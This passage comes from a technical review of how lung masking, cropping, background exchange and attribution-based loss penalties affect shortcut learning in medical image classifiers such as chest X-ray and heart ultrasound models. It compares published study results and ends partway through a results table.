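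| Images | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.639 | 0.623 |
| Masked | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.630 | 0.566 |
| Cropped | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.641 | 0.593 |
| Contrast-enhanced | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.642 | 0.624 |

Masking lowered the diagnostic AUROC by 0.005 in the internal test and by 0.046 in the external one. The standard deviation between training runs was at most 0.005 for diagnosis, so chance differences in training are unlikely to explain the external drop. Cropping had almost no effect on diagnosis in either test.

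The masked model seems to have learned something that worked in Boston but transferred poorly to Stanford. If the mask had mainly hidden signs of disease, the model should have lost about as much performance in Boston as at Stanford. The mask's artificial edge or its shape could be responsible. The masks may also have been worse at Stanford, since CheXmask agreed least with the physicians' corrections on CheXpert. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but all of them fit the better result for cropping, which adds no edge inside the image and depends less on the exact outline.

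### Race as a diffuse cue

Neural networks can predict a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists cannot. A diagnostic model could use race as a shortcut if a disease is more common, or more often recorded, in one group. The cue is spread across the image, and Sutariya and Petersen cite earlier work that predicted race using only the number of pixels at each brightness level.

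The researchers measured how much racial information a diagnostic model had encoded by freezing the part of the network that turns an image into features, then training a new final layer to predict race from those features. As with chest drains, a model can encode race without using it for the diagnosis.

Masking and cropping both made race harder to predict on Stanford's CheXpert dataset, but made little difference on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston. The features therefore still contained about as much racial information for the Boston patients. The new layer that predicted race was trained only on Boston patients, so its lower scores at Stanford may partly mean that the patterns it used did not apply there. Diagnosis also transferred less well with masking.

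Sutariya and Petersen favour cropping because it made race harder to predict at Stanford while lowering diagnostic AUROC by only 0.004, and because it avoids the artificial edges of a mask. The evidence that cropping makes diagnoses fairer is weaker. At Stanford, the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups was 0.078 with full images, 0.068 with cropped ones and 0.079 with masked ones. In Boston, the difference was slightly larger with cropped images than with full ones. The study gives no margin of error for these differences.

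### Cropping at Leeds and Granada

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, tested cropping on a different task. They trained ten published network designs on 20,515 images from the UK's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID), leaving out those from the Leeds area. They then retrained the best three on images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. The external tests used 11,204 images from Leeds and 852 from a hospital in Granada.

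Cropping made the models slightly worse in Leeds. The AUROC of the best one, XceptionNet, was 0.77 with cropped images and 0.78 with full ones. In Granada, two of the three models improved marginally. But the Granada collection includes images that its compilers had already cropped. These resemble the cropped training images, so the gain may have had nothing to do with shortcuts.

Harkness and colleagues suggest that the models did worse in Leeds because cropping had removed shortcuts such as text, which heat maps highlighted in full images. If so, the text must have been useful in Leeds as well as in the training hospitals. This is plausible because British hospitals put words such as "supine" on images taken in bed or sitting up, and sicker patients are more likely to be imaged this way. In the training data, 83% of the COVID-19 images and 65% of the others were AP.

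Cropping removes the word but not the other features of an AP image, such as the larger heart shadow. The cropped XceptionNet produced more false alarms on AP images than the full-image version did. Cropping also did not remove differences in performance between men and women or between ethnic groups. Among patients with pneumonia from another cause, the cropped model's error rate was 51%, compared with 40% for the full-image model. Harkness and colleagues interpret another of their comparisons as a sign that cropping made the model better at distinguishing this kind of pneumonia, so their evidence is mixed.

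### Tight and loose masks

A mask's effect may also depend on its width. Miao and colleagues compared full images with tightly and loosely masked versions, using 10,486 images from ChestX-ray14. They trained two CNNs to detect masses, nodules, pneumonia, oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) and fibrosis (scarring). They scored each image's normality as 1 minus the highest of its five disease probabilities, without training the networks to recognise normal images.

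| Network | Images | Average AUROC, five findings | AUROC, pneumonia | AUROC, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Full | 0.794 | 0.711 | 0.772 |
| ResNet50 | Tight mask | 0.786 | 0.694 | 0.769 |
| ResNet50 | Loose mask | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.791 |
| DenseNet-121 | Full | 0.783 | 0.706 | 0.777 |
| DenseNet-121 | Tight mask | 0.777 | 0.682 | 0.777 |
| DenseNet-121 | Loose mask | 0.782 | 0.698 | 0.773 |

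The tight mask slightly lowered the average AUROC of both networks, by about as much as the scores varied between random splits of the data. AUROC fell most for pneumonia and did not fall for nodules, which usually lie well inside the lung. Miao and colleagues think the tight mask removed useful context around the hilum and the edge of the lung. Consistent with this, the loose mask recovered most of the loss.

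The loose mask also improved ResNet50's recognition of normal images from 0.772 to 0.791, a statistically significant difference. Miao and colleagues suggest using loose masks to screen out healthy patients. But DenseNet-121 showed no such gain, so the evidence for a general recommendation is weak.

These results are all internal, so they don't show whether either mask helps at another hospital. Miao and colleagues also split the data by image instead of by patient. ChestX-ray14 averages between three and four images per patient, so the same people could appear in both the training and test sets. They expect the comparison between masks to hold anyway, because every version used the same splits. But a network may recognise a returning patient from the bones, body shape or implants outside the lungs. Models trained on full images would then benefit more from the overlap, and the study would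 overstate the drop in performance caused by the tight mask.

### The COVID-19 studies that favour segmentation

Several COVID-19 studies recommend segmenting the lungs, but two of them also found that it lowered their models' scores. They differ from the studies above mainly in how they interpret a lower score.

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, trained three CNNs to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. Their 2,678 images came from eight sources. One online collection supplied 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images. The RSNA pneumonia-detection contest dataset supplied almost all the normal images and most of the other pneumonia images, but no COVID-19 images. The team masked the images, cropped them to the lungs and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive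 calls that are correct with the share of actual cases detected. A perfect score is 1.

The best average F1 score was 0.92 with full images and 0.88 with segmented ones. The COVID-19 score fell from 0.94 to 0.83, while the score for normal lungs hardly changed. Heat maps averaged over the test set showed that the full-image models often focused on the upper corners, where text usually appears. Teixeira and colleagues concluded that the lower scores were more realistic.

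They also trained networks to identify the source of an image. The average F1 score for the two main sources fell from 0.93 with full images to 0.78 with segmented ones, so segmentation had removed some cues to the source. The score for RSNA images was still 0.91. Some of the remaining success could come from the disease itself, because a network that recognises COVID-19 can usually rule out RSNA. Some could come from image quality inside the lungs, such as contrast and sharpness, which a mask does not change. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that both can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets.

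Teixeira and colleagues then trained models on COVID-19 images from one source and tested them on COVID-19 images from others. The best AUROC was 0.90. This shows that a segmented model can transfer, but it doesn't show that segmentation helped, because the team didn't run the same test with full images. RSNA also supplied negative images to both the training and test sets.

Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* They trained four CNNs on about 4,300 images from COVIDx, the mixed-source dataset. Accuracy fell after segmentation. The best network on full images, InceptionV3, classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.9% for the segmented method they recommend. They recommend it because its heat maps lay within the lungs and it raised fewer false alarms. They did not test the models on external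 data.

Heat maps are weak evidence here, because a map will almost inevitably centre on the lungs once the rest of the image is blank. The map doesn't show whether the network is responding to pneumonia or to the sharpness of a particular scanner's images. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps help to identify a model's mistakes. At two hospitals in Hanoi, 57% of their CNN's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced this to 50%, but keeping the half the model was most confident about reduced it to 42%. At the training hospital, choosing by heat map was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

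Only one of the three studies found higher scores after segmentation. In *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022), Aslani and colleagues cleaned 18,133 NCCID images in stages. The AUROC for COVID-19 rose from 0.72 on the raw data to 0.75 after they removed abdominal X-rays and side views, and to 0.81 when they trained and tested separate models for AP and PA images. Evening out the contrast, masking the lungs and cropping the images then raised it to 0.88 for AP images and 0.82 for PA images.

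Aslani and colleagues applied the last three steps together, so their results don't show whether the mask caused the gain. Cropping makes the lungs larger in the network's input, and better contrast may make faint disease easier to detect. The researchers also tested only on held-out images from the same database. Removing a useful shortcut should lower the score on those images, so the increase is not evidence that they removed one. Harkness and colleagues trained on a later version of the same database and found no overall benefit from cropping when they tested at other hospitals.

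### Why a lower score is ambiguous

A network's score can fall after masking because the mask hid a shortcut, a real sign of disease, or both. The earlier example of the portable-style marker shows why an internal test isn't enough to identify the cause. At the training hospital, the network was right 75% of the time by following the marker, and would have been right 60% of the time using only the faint sign in the lungs. Masking the marker therefore lowers internal accuracy from 75% to 60%.

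If the stronger cue is instead a real sign outside the mask, such as fluid below the visible lung, and is as reliable as the marker, masking lowers internal accuracy by the same amount. The table also shows the results at a second hospital.

| What the mask hides | Training hospital, full | Training hospital, masked | Second hospital, full | Second hospital, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A marker that has the opposite link to disease at the second hospital | 75% | 60% | 25% | 60% |
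| A real sign of disease | 75% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| A marker that has the same link to disease at the second hospital | 75% | 60% | 75% | 60% |

An external test can distinguish the first case from the second, but not the second from the third. If two hospitals share the habit behind a shortcut, masking can remove the shortcut and still lower the external score. Harkness and colleagues explain their Leeds result this way. Ruling out that explanation requires a test at a hospital with different habits, or test images in which the suspected cue is equally common among diseased and healthy patients.

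In Teixeira and colleagues' study, masking may have removed a shortcut, diseased tissue, or both. The sources were easier to tell apart on full images, which suggests that masking removed a shortcut. But COVID-19 can also hide the edge of the lung, and a mask that cuts off diseased tissue would lower the COVID-19 score without affecting normal lungs. The team reduced this risk by correcting poor masks by hand. Their segmentation network also tended to leave out the part of the lung that overlaps the heart.

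### When the hospital predicts the disease

These studies may disagree because the value of masking depends on the training data. Masking should help most when diseased and healthy images come from different sources and the cues to the source lie outside the lungs. It should hurt performance most when the source is only weakly correlated with the disease and tissue outside the lungs helps with the diagnosis.

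Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested a similar question by controlling how strongly hospital and diagnosis were linked. They trained CNNs to detect cardiomegaly on images from PadChest and the NIH. In one version of the data, 90% of the diseased images came from one hospital and 90% of the healthy ones from the other, and the test set reversed the pattern. In a second version, both hospitals supplied equal shares of each class. They repeated the experiment for pneumonia, with projection in place of hospital. For the masked models, they scrambled the pixels outside a chosen region during training. The table shows average AUROCs over ten training runs.

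| Finding | What predicts the label in training | Full images | Masked training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | Hospital, reversed in the test | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Cardiomegaly | Disease only | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pneumonia | Projection, reversed in the test | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Pneumonia | Disease only | 0.76 | 0.50 |

For both findings, masking helped when the training data contained a misleading link and hurt when they did not. The improvement for cardiomegaly is uncertain because the masked models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 between runs. The improvement for pneumonia is larger, with AUROC rising from 0.20 to 0.56. The full-image model's score of 0.20 means that it mostly relied on the projection. The masked model no longer did so, but its score of 0.56 means that it had learned little about pneumonia.

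For cardiomegaly, Viviano and colleagues hid the edges of the image and kept a large circle that included the heart. For pneumonia, they used boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease, which cover a much smaller area than the lungs. They also tested every model on full images, which puts the models trained on masked images at a disadvantage and probably makes masking look more harmful than it is. The direction of the results supports the explanation, but their size is weak evidence of what a lung mask would do, which they did not test.

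The cardiomegaly experiment also suggests that heat maps can be a misleading way to judge a mask. The masked models ranked patients better than the ordinary models when the hospital link reversed, yet on full test images their heat maps highlighted the shoulders even more.

The other studies fit the explanation less directly. Sutariya and Petersen trained on a single hospital and had taken steps to reduce bias, such as using one image per patient and varying the images during training. They suggest that masking or cropping might affect a more biased model differently. Harkness and colleagues used a national database with positive and negative patients from the same health service, so recognising an image's source was less useful to their models than to models trained on COVIDx. But these studies also differ in their diseases, networks and masks, any of which could explain the different results.

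Masking should help most in the COVID-19 studies with the most heavily confounded data, but none of those studies compared masked and full images on external data. Teixeira and colleagues came closest with a cross-source test, which they ran only on masked images. Running it on full images as well would show whether masking improves performance across sources enough to justify the 0.11 drop in the COVID-19 score.

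## What happens when backgrounds or lungs are exchanged between patients during training?

Region exchange trains the classifier on whole-chest images that combine one patient's lungs with another patient's background, so the background no longer indicates who is ill. Unlike masking, it needs lung masks only during training, and the trained classifier works on ordinary X-rays.

### Why a borrowed background stops predicting the label

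The developer takes patient i, draws another patient j at random, and combines their images:

new image = Mᵢ × Iᵢ + (1 − Mᵢ) × Bⱼ

Here Mᵢ is patient i's lung mask and Iᵢ is patient i's X-ray. Bⱼ is patient j's X-ray with the lungs removed and the gap filled in. The new image keeps patient i's label.

If the draw ignores everything about patient i, a marker or a line of text in the background is equally likely to end up on a diseased image and on a healthy one. The background is then independent of both the lungs and the label, which means that

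P(disease | lungs, background) = P(disease | lungs)

When backgrounds are exchanged between patients during training, a network can't improve its estimate by using the background. The developer doesn't need to know which cue was the problem, because the exchange replaces everything outside the lungs.

In the earlier example, a portable-style marker appeared on 75% of diseased images and 25% of healthy ones, or 50% overall, so a random background has the marker half the time. If half of the training images get a random background, the marker appears on 62.5% of the diseased images, the average of 75% and 50%. The last column of the table is for a network that makes the best use of both the marker and the faint disease sign. It detects the sign on 60% of diseased images and 40% of healthy ones.

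| Training images with a random background | Marker on diseased images | Marker on healthy images | Loss using the marker alone | Accuracy where the marker's link is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 0.562 | 25% |
| Half | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.662 | 25% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 60% |

Exchanging half of the backgrounds reduces the marker's contribution to lowering the loss by about three-quarters. But the marker is still slightly more reliable than the faint sign (62.5% versus 60%), so the best rule follows the marker whenever the two conflict. The network's yes-or-no decisions change only when more than 60% of the images have a random background.

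The result also depends on how the developer chooses patient j. Slika, Dornaika and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformer-based Model for Severity Quantification of Lung Pneumonia*, describe an earlier method that exchanged lungs only between images of the same class. This keeps the labels simple, but every diseased pair of lungs gets a diseased patient's background, so the marker stays at 75% and 25%.

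Exchanging backgrounds works well on everyday photographs. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tested it on a dataset of land birds and water birds. In one experiment, every training image showed a bird in its usual habitat, while the test images also included birds in the wrong one. Exchanging backgrounds during training raised worst-group accuracy from 33% to 92%. However, the dataset's creators had made all its images by pasting birds onto landscapes, so the training images with exchanged backgrounds looked much like the test images, whereas a hospital's X-rays are not made by pasting lungs onto backgrounds.

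### Seams, sizes and leftovers

Pasting can leave a visible seam. If only some training images are hybrids, a network could learn to ignore the marker when there is a seam and rely on it when there isn't. Unedited X-rays have no seams, so the network would use the shortcut on every patient. Exchanging every background prevents this, but then the network never trains on an unedited image.

A seam can also become a shortcut if it is more common in one class. Athalye and Arnaout (2023) ran into this problem in *Domain-guided data augmentation for deep learning on medical imaging*, where they pasted the chest from one fetal ultrasound image into another to train a network to recognise five standard views. For each view, 85% to 93% of the images were suitable for pasting, compared with only 41% of the images that showed none of the views, because many of those contained no chest. Unaltered images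 therefore came mostly from the "none" class. The test images were all unaltered, and when the network misclassified them, it tended to label them "none".

CheXmask's masks tend to be worse for AP images, which usually show sicker patients. If a developer exchanged backgrounds or lungs only in images with good masks, seams would be rarer among the sick, and a network could learn to treat the absence of a seam as a sign of disease. Using the same share of hybrid images in each class avoids this.

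Lungs also differ in size and shape, and the inner edge of the left lung follows the patient's own heart. Lungs pasted into another chest may leave a gap or cover part of the heart. Athalye and Arnaout stretched or shrank each pasted chest to fit the space. Resizing lungs this way would hide some signs of disease, such as the small lung caused by a collapsed lobe. Pairing patients whose lungs are the same size would avoid the gap, but it would bring back a link between background and label, because disease affects lung size.

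If patient j's mask is too small, a rim of that patient's lung stays in the background. Roder and Schweighofer tested the same error on bird images. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply when they labelled a patch of the image as bird only if the bird filled it, which left parts of birds in the backgrounds, but fell only slightly when they counted any patch with at least one pixel of bird. This suggests making lung masks too large rather than too small, although a large mask also transfers wires and tubing near patient i's lungs, along with patient i's label. How they filled the gap mattered less, since filling it with the image's average colour came within a few percentage points of the best method, a generative network. *MaskMedPaint* (2024) goes further by generating new backgrounds with a diffusion model.

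Finally, the background may contain signs of the disease. If an enlarged heart, rather than a marker, appears on 75% of diseased images and 25% of healthy ones, a full exchange likewise leaves it on 50% of each. Masking out the heart hides the sign, but exchange also creates contradictory examples, such as an enlarged heart on an image labelled as having no cardiomegaly. The network learns to ignore the heart, even in real patients. To detect cardiomegaly, a developer has to move the heart along with the lungs. Fluid outside the lung mask causes the same problem for pleural effusion.

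### BackMix and heart ultrasound

The best medical evidence for exchanging backgrounds comes from ultrasound. In *BackMix*, Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024) trained a CNN to recognise four standard views of the heart. An ultrasound image of the heart is a triangle or trapezoid, called the sector, on a black background with text and measurements around it. The text can reveal the view because operators and machines add different information to different views.

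BackMix separates each training image into sector and background, fills the empty areas with black, and places the sector on the background of another randomly chosen training image. The training set had 14,569 images from a hospital in Boston, and the external test set had 2,565 images of healthy volunteers from 18 sites in 15 countries. The team compared BackMix with several other ways of altering the training images, including CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. The last column shows how much of the Grad-CAM attribution map fell inside the sector on external images.

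| Training images | Accuracy, internal | Accuracy, external | Attribution inside the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.7% | 88.7% | 79.5% |
| Background blacked out | 96.2% | 89.8% | 80.8% |
| Background pixels shuffled | 96.6% | 89.9% | 82.1% |
| CutMix | 97.9% | 89.1% | 73.2% |
| BackMix | 96.9% | 92.4% | 85.6% |

BackMix lowered internal accuracy slightly and cut the external error rate by about a third, from 11.3% to 7.6%. This would be expected if the network had stopped using a shortcut that worked mainly in Boston. The attribution maps support this explanation, and they are more informative than maps of masked images because the test images still had backgrounds that the network could have used.

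Blacking out the background helped much less. Bransby and colleagues think this is because the blacked-out training images looked too different from the test images, which were not blacked out. If so, the comparison is unfair to masking, but it still favours exchange for a hospital that wants to avoid masking its images.

CutMix had the best internal accuracy and the lowest share of attribution inside the sector. This may be because a patch of background contributes as much to the label as a patch of heart of the same size, so training rewards the network for using both. Roder and Schweighofer found a similar effect when they trained a network on images of birds in their usual habitats. Adding CutMix, colour changes and Mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels, reduced worst-group accuracy from 33% to 16%. They suspect that these changes strengthened the network's reliance on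 the background. Mixing images therefore doesn't weaken a shortcut unless the label follows the region that shows the disease.

### Masks for one image in twenty

Bransby and colleagues also tested BackMix with masks for only some of the training images. They exchanged backgrounds within that group and left the other images unaltered. Masks for 5% of the images, about 730, raised external accuracy to 90.8%, giving more than half of the full improvement. With masks for 1%, external accuracy was 90.3%.

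They then gave the exchanged images more weight in the loss. If f is the share of images with masks, each exchanged image has a weight of 1 + λ(1 − f), and every other image has a weight of 1 − λf. The average weight is 1 for any λ. With f = 0.05 and λ = 2, the weights are 2.9 and 0.9, so the exchanged images make up 14.5% of the total weight instead of 5%. External accuracy was 91.4% with λ = 1 and 91.3% with λ = 2. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points depending on which 5% of the images had masks, so the benefit of weighting is uncertain.

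A reviewer noted that validation images from the training hospital would tend to favour λ = 0, because the shortcut still works on them. In their published reply, Bransby and colleagues pointed to the better results with λ = 1 and 2 and recommended trying a range of values. But those results came from the external test, so a developer with images from only one hospital can't choose λ this way.

The success with so few masks is surprising given the marker example, where exchanging 5% of the backgrounds would only reduce the marker's frequency on diseased images from 75% to 73.75%. One possible explanation is that the heart shows the view clearly, so a network can learn to classify the exchanged images from the heart and then do the same with the other images. Pneumonia is often much fainter, so a few exchanged X-rays might have less effect.

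No published study appears to have tested BackMix on chest X-rays, and ultrasound is an easier case. In ultrasound, the anatomy lies inside the sector, so changing the background cannot remove a sign of disease. Every image already has a sharp border around the sector, and black filling blends into a background that is mostly black. On a chest X-ray, the background contains the heart, ribs and chest wall, and the edge of the lung is part of the diagnosis. The closest chest X-ray evidence is an experiment by Viviano and colleagues, where scrambling the pixels outside a chosen region helped only when hospital or projection was a misleading cue.

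### Exchanging lungs to score pneumonia

Other researchers have exchanged lungs to get more training images from a small labelled dataset. Their methods can also weaken a background shortcut, but a better score does not show that this happened, because more varied training images can improve even a model that uses no shortcut.

Slika, Dornaika and Hammoudi (2025), in *Parallel VMamba and Attention-Based Pneumonia Severity Prediction from CXRs*, predicted how severe a patient's pneumonia was. Radiologists scored each lung from 0 to 4 for the extent of the disease and from 0 to 4 for opacity, so each patient had two totals from 0 to 8. Such labels are expensive, and the main dataset had only 1,878 training images.

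The method, Segmented Lung Replacement, has two forms. The self-replacement form mirrors one or both lungs and puts them back into the same patient's image. The cross-replacement form inserts one or both lungs from other patients, so a healthy lung can appear beside a severely diseased one. The new label is the sum of the scores of the lungs in the resulting image. Using both forms expands each batch from 16 images to 144. The table shows the average error on the two scales for 495 test images from the same dataset.

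| Changes to the training images | Error, extent | Error, opacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 0.354 |
| Flips, small rotations and noise | 0.372 | 0.353 |
| Self-replacement | 0.366 | 0.348 |
| Cross-replacement | 0.360 | 0.342 |

Cross-replacement did best, but it reduced the error by only 0.014 points for extent and 0.012 for opacity. The study doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so chance could explain some of the difference. The team had already enlarged the training set to 5,634 images with an earlier form of lung replacement, so the first row probably doesn't represent a model trained without any exchange.

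Self-replacement keeps each patient's lungs with that patient's own background, so a marker associated with severe disease should stay associated with it. Cross-replacement of both lungs should break this link if the patients are chosen at random. Replacing one lung should only weaken it, because half of the score still belongs to the patient who supplied the background. Cross-replacement's small advantage is consistent with less use of shortcuts, but Slika and colleagues attribute it to the greater variety of lungs. An internal test can't distinguish between these explanations.

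They also trained the model on images from a second dataset, then tested it on COVID-19 images from the same dataset. This shows that the design can learn another scoring system, but it is not an external test.

### The Lung Swapping Autoencoder

Instead of cutting and pasting parts of X-rays, Zhou, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *Lung Swapping Autoencoder*, trained a network to generate an X-ray with one patient's anatomy and another's lung texture. They reasoned that diseases such as COVID-19 change the texture of the lungs much more than their shape.

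One encoder turns an X-ray into a code for its structure, and another encodes its texture. A decoder builds an image from the two codes. When both codes come from the same patient, training penalises any difference between the decoded image and the original. When they come from different patients, another network is trained to distinguish the decoded image from a real X-ray, which pushes the decoder to produce realistic images. Two further losses use a lung mask. One compares small patches inside the lungs with the X-ray that supplied the texture, and the other keeps the area outside the lungs close to the X-ray that supplied the structure. The decoder generates the whole image, so there is no pasted edge, and the lungs already fit the chest.

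Zhou and colleagues used the hybrids to predict which COVID-19 patients would need a ventilator. They had 340 images from two institutions and trained on 250 in each split of the data. For each training image, they generated two hybrids that kept its texture and label but had the structure of healthy patients from ChestX-ray14. Across three splits, the hybrids raised the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.920, while Mixup raised it to 0.908. Each test set had only 20 patients who needed a ventilator and 40 who did not, which makes 800 pairs of one patient from each group. The gain of 0.016 means the model ranked about 13 more of those pairs correctly.

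On an external test set of 53 images from a third institution, the AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.799, and the error rate, averaged over the two classes, fell from 32.0% to 24.7%. The healthy patients had no connection to the COVID-19 patients, so the hybrids' backgrounds should have been unrelated to the outcome, and less reliance on the background could explain part of the improvement. But the study was about scarce labels and did not measure shortcut use. It also gives no Mixup result for the third institution, so the gain may simply come from more varied training images.

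The hybrids' labels are less reliable than those of pasted images, because the generator might not transfer the disease. Five radiologists compared hybrids with the images that supplied their texture, and on average found the same disease in only 60% of the hybrids. The generator might also transfer a scanner's grain as part of the texture. Generating more than two hybrids per image brought no consistent improvement. Zhou and colleagues suggest that extra hybrids add new chest shapes but no new examples of diseased tissue.

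### Pasting chests in fetal ultrasound

Athalye and Arnaout were also mainly concerned with scarce labels, though they mention that models can rely on tubes and other equipment. They first tested whether pasted images could replace real ones. They trained a model on almost 65,000 hybrids and 7,000 unaltered images, which together used only 13% of the original training images. It did about as well as a model trained on all the originals, with F1 scores of 0.92 against 0.93 on specialist heart scans and 0.81 against 0.79 on routine screening scans of the same patients. Neither difference was statistically significant.

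Athalye and Arnaout then compared pasting with ordinary changes such as rotation, blurring and zooming, altering about half of the images in every class. Pasting gave a lower F1 score on the specialist scans (0.853 against 0.869) and a higher one on the screening scans (0.746 against 0.724). It also produced about 20% fewer false detections of a standard view on the screening scans. Most of the training images were specialist scans, so pasting helped on the less familiar kind of image. Weaker shortcut use would produce this pattern, but so would less overfitting, which is their explanation. Their method also moves the whole chest, including the heart, so the results are weak evidence of how well lungs alone would transfer between X-rays.

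### Covering the corners at random

Developers can also make part of the background less useful to a model without a mask or a second patient's image. *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) randomly covered the upper corners of its training images, where markers and notes usually appear, with black patches 20% of the image's height and 25% of its width. It covered the upper left corner with a probability of 70% and the upper right with a probability of 85%, independently, and never covered the lower corners. Both upper corners were therefore visible in only 4.5% of the training images.

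Covering a corner, unlike exchanging it, leaves the marker as strongly linked to disease wherever it is still visible. Suppose the marker in the earlier example is always in the upper right corner, and that corner is visible in 15% of the training images. The marker then lowers the average loss by only 0.02, compared with 0.13 without covering, and the network must learn to predict disease without it in the other 85%. But following the marker is still the best rule for an uncovered image, and every corner is uncovered once the model is in use. Always covering the corners, in training and in use, would prevent the network from relying on the marker.

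Drexel and colleagues did not separately measure the effect of covering. RadPRISM learns from X-rays and reports, matching each image with separate passages about 19 topics, such as the heart or chest drains. Their comparisons vary how the model uses the reports, which text encoder it has, or whether it learns from reports at all. None removes only the corner patches, so the average AUROC of 0.861 on images from Stanford is not evidence that covering helped. The team also did not retrain RadPRISM's image encoder, so covering could change how later layers used a marker but not whether the encoder represented it.

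Covering the corners also leaves cues in the middle of the image. RadPRISM's AUROC for pneumothorax at Stanford was 0.973, but its point of strongest attention fell within the radiologists' marked area in only 10% of cases. Drexel and colleagues think that the line at the edge of the lung was too fine for the input resolution, and that the model probably relied on context such as chest drains.

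## Can a model see the whole image and still learn to ignore the background?

Region exchange and corner patches change the training images. Developers can instead change the loss to penalise the network when its output depends on pixels outside the lungs. The classifier then works on whole, unaltered X-rays, both in training and in use. This can work very well when the misleading cue lies in the background. But the penalty relies on attribution maps, which indicate which parts of the image influenced the output but not which features in those parts mattered.

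### Adding attribution to the loss

At each training step, the program computes an attribution map for every image in the batch and adds up the attribution outside the lungs:

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (1 − M) × |A|

Here M is 1 inside the lung mask and 0 outside it, A is each pixel's attribution, and the sum covers the whole image. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. The attributions depend on the network's weights, so the optimiser can compute which weight changes would reduce attribution in the background.

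The simplest attribution map is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. Suppose a model's score is w₁ × (lung signal) + w₂ × (marker signal). The gradient for the marker is w₂, so the penalty pushes w₂ towards zero, and the marker loses its influence if λ is large enough.

A deep network is harder to control because the gradient only describes small changes. Making a marker slightly brighter may have no effect on the output even if removing it would reverse the diagnosis. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. An early method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalises them, but on large images the network can satisfy the penalty by shrinking its gradients everywhere, without making the lungs more important than the background. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli,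 2024) reports this in a test on photographs of dogs.

### How ISNet traces a score back to the pixels

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, replaced the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They call the resulting classifier ISNet, for implicit segmentation neural network. LRP starts with the network's score for one class, before its conversion into a probability, and passes this amount backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels. Each unit shares out its amount, called relevance, among its inputs according to how much each one contributed:

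Rⱼ = Σₖ [wⱼₖ × aⱼ / (zₖ ± ε)] × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the value of input j, wⱼₖ is the weight connecting it to unit k, zₖ is the sum of the contributions to unit k, and Rₖ is the relevance that has reached unit k. The small constant ε, which takes the sign of zₖ, prevents division by zero and reduces noise in the map.

For example, suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and its inputs contributed 5 and −1, which add up to 4. Ignoring ε, the inputs receive relevances of 2 × 5/4 = 2.5 and 2 × (−1/4) = −0.5, which still add up to 2. In the finished map, pixels with positive relevance raised the class score and those with negative relevance lowered it.

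ISNet's heatmap loss first takes the absolute value of every pixel, because a background cue that lowers a score can also change the diagnosis. It then divides the map by the average relevance inside the lungs, so the network can't reduce the loss by shrinking the whole map, which was the problem with RRR. Finally, it averages the background pixels, giving the highest values the most weight, so that a large empty background doesn't dilute the relevance of a small marker.

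With the usual settings, the loss is ln(1 + r), where r is this weighted average. It is 0 when the background has no relevance, 0.095 when r is 0.1, and 0.693 when r is 1 and the background matters as much as the lungs. A second term keeps the total relevance inside the lungs within a set range, which prevents the heatmap from vanishing or growing without limit. Training minimises (1 − P) × classification loss + P × heatmap loss, where P is between 0 and 1.

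ISNet needs a map for every class. If the loss penalised only the COVID-19 map, the network could still exploit a marker that usually accompanies COVID-19. It could use the marker to lower its scores for pneumonia and normal lungs, leaving COVID-19 with the highest score.

The lung mask is used only in the heatmap loss, so after training, developers can discard the masks and the LRP calculation and keep an ordinary classifier that takes full images. By contrast, when Bassi and colleagues gave full images to a model trained on masked ones, its macro F1 (the average F1 score across classes) fell from 0.645 to 0.217. An ISNet built on DenseNet-121 is also 70% to 108% faster in use than a U-Net followed by a DenseNet-121, and has almost 80% fewer parameters.

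### A planted shape in the background

To test whether the penalty works, Bassi and colleagues added a shape to the background of each training image according to its label, with a triangle for COVID-19 and a circle for other pneumonia. They then tested the networks on images with the same shapes, no shapes, and misleading shapes from a different class. The table shows macro F1 scores. GAIN is a method that penalises Grad-CAM maps instead of gradients or LRP maps.

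| Method | Shape present | Shape absent | Shape misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Segment, then classify | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| RRR | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| GAIN | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |

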